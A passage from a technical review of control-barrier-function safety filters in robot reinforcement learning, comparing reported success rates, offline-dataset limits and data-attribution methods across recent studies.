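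Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot this way. Without a filter, it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. A policy trained without the safety measures stumbled on those stairs. The researchers do not report how often either policy failed.

Later tests found smaller gains. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), the barrier reward raised the success rate among 20 obstacles from 80.6 to 84.4 per cent without a filter, while adding a filter to the ordinary policy raised it to 89.2 per cent. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with CBF-RL, and it succeeded almost as often with the filter off (84.3 per cent) as with it on (84.8 per cent). The policy thus no longer depended on its filter, but it did worse outside its training layouts, succeeding in 61, 46 and 31 per cent of runs in three unfamiliar ones, even with the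 filter on.

Discouraging a policy from needing the filter's corrections may even do harm. Cinun and Hu's own method lets the policy take account of how the filter changes each proposal, and also rewards it for needing little correction. When they removed this reward, the success rate rose from 61.4 to 76.2 per cent in the least familiar layout, but fell slightly in the most familiar one.

Another remedy is to weaken the filter gradually during training, as in *Guided by Guardrails* (2025), so that the policy learns what lies beyond the boundary. This sacrifices some safety during training. If the filter can stay on permanently, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same one in training and in operation, which avoids the shift. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), policies trained behind a filter with strict guarantees performed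 at least as well as unfiltered ones on two simulated tasks and had no violations during training.

### The price of a fixed dataset

Caution about unfamiliar states can also block safe inputs. In the swimmer task, Tabbara and Sibai tested FISOR, which learns a cautious policy directly from the recordings. It almost never broke the speed limit, but it earned less reward than the worst run in the dataset. Their own filter was much less restrictive, but it also kept some runs in the image task from reaching the goal.

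*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) criticises conservative barrier functions for greatly underestimating the safe region, but its results for a simulated vehicle support this only weakly. On the paper's measure, the conservative function's safe set had a volume of 90.9 per cent, compared with 92.6 per cent for V-OCBF and 81.9 per cent for an ordinary neural barrier function. The difference in safety was larger, with 93.6 per cent of runs safe under the conservative filter and 98.3 per cent under V-OCBF.

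Their method avoids using a learned dynamics model to predict the effects of inputs that are absent from the recordings. It scores each state by the lowest safety margin that follows it in the data, and gives more weight to the better outcomes in the recordings. When Tayal and colleagues trained a barrier function through a learned dynamics model instead, only 94.6 per cent of runs were safe. This is a milder version of the model exploitation that affects controllers built from a single batch of data.

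No training method can recover information that the data lack, and bad data can add errors. *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Li, Li and Chen, 2026) estimates how much each training example contributed to a safety predictor's errors in dangerous situations. Removing the most harmful 10 per cent of examples and retraining reduced the prediction error by 35.6 per cent. In a simulation with 16 obstacles, collisions fell from three to zero. This small test suggests that engineers should check a fixed dataset's quality as well as its size.

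Training on a fixed dataset also can't correct mistakes that appear only in use. If a filter wrongly approves an input in some state, it will approve that input again the next time the machine reaches that state. Engineers can record the failure and retrain the filter with the new data, but this starts the episodic loop.

None of the three main studies compares its method with on-policy aggregation (collecting data under the current policy or filter) when both use the same amount of data. Tabbara and Sibai trained their competing filters on the same recordings. Huang and colleagues gave every policy 200 demonstrations, none of them recorded in response to a policy's mistakes. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of training in a simulator.

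A fair test on the robot arm would give one policy 150 varied demonstrations and a second policy 150 corrections, recorded when the filtered policy got stuck. Collecting the corrections would take an operator's time but need not be dangerous, since the filter prevented every collision in the published runs. Tabbara and Sibai have a stronger reason to avoid rollouts, because they are still training the filter that would have to protect the machine.
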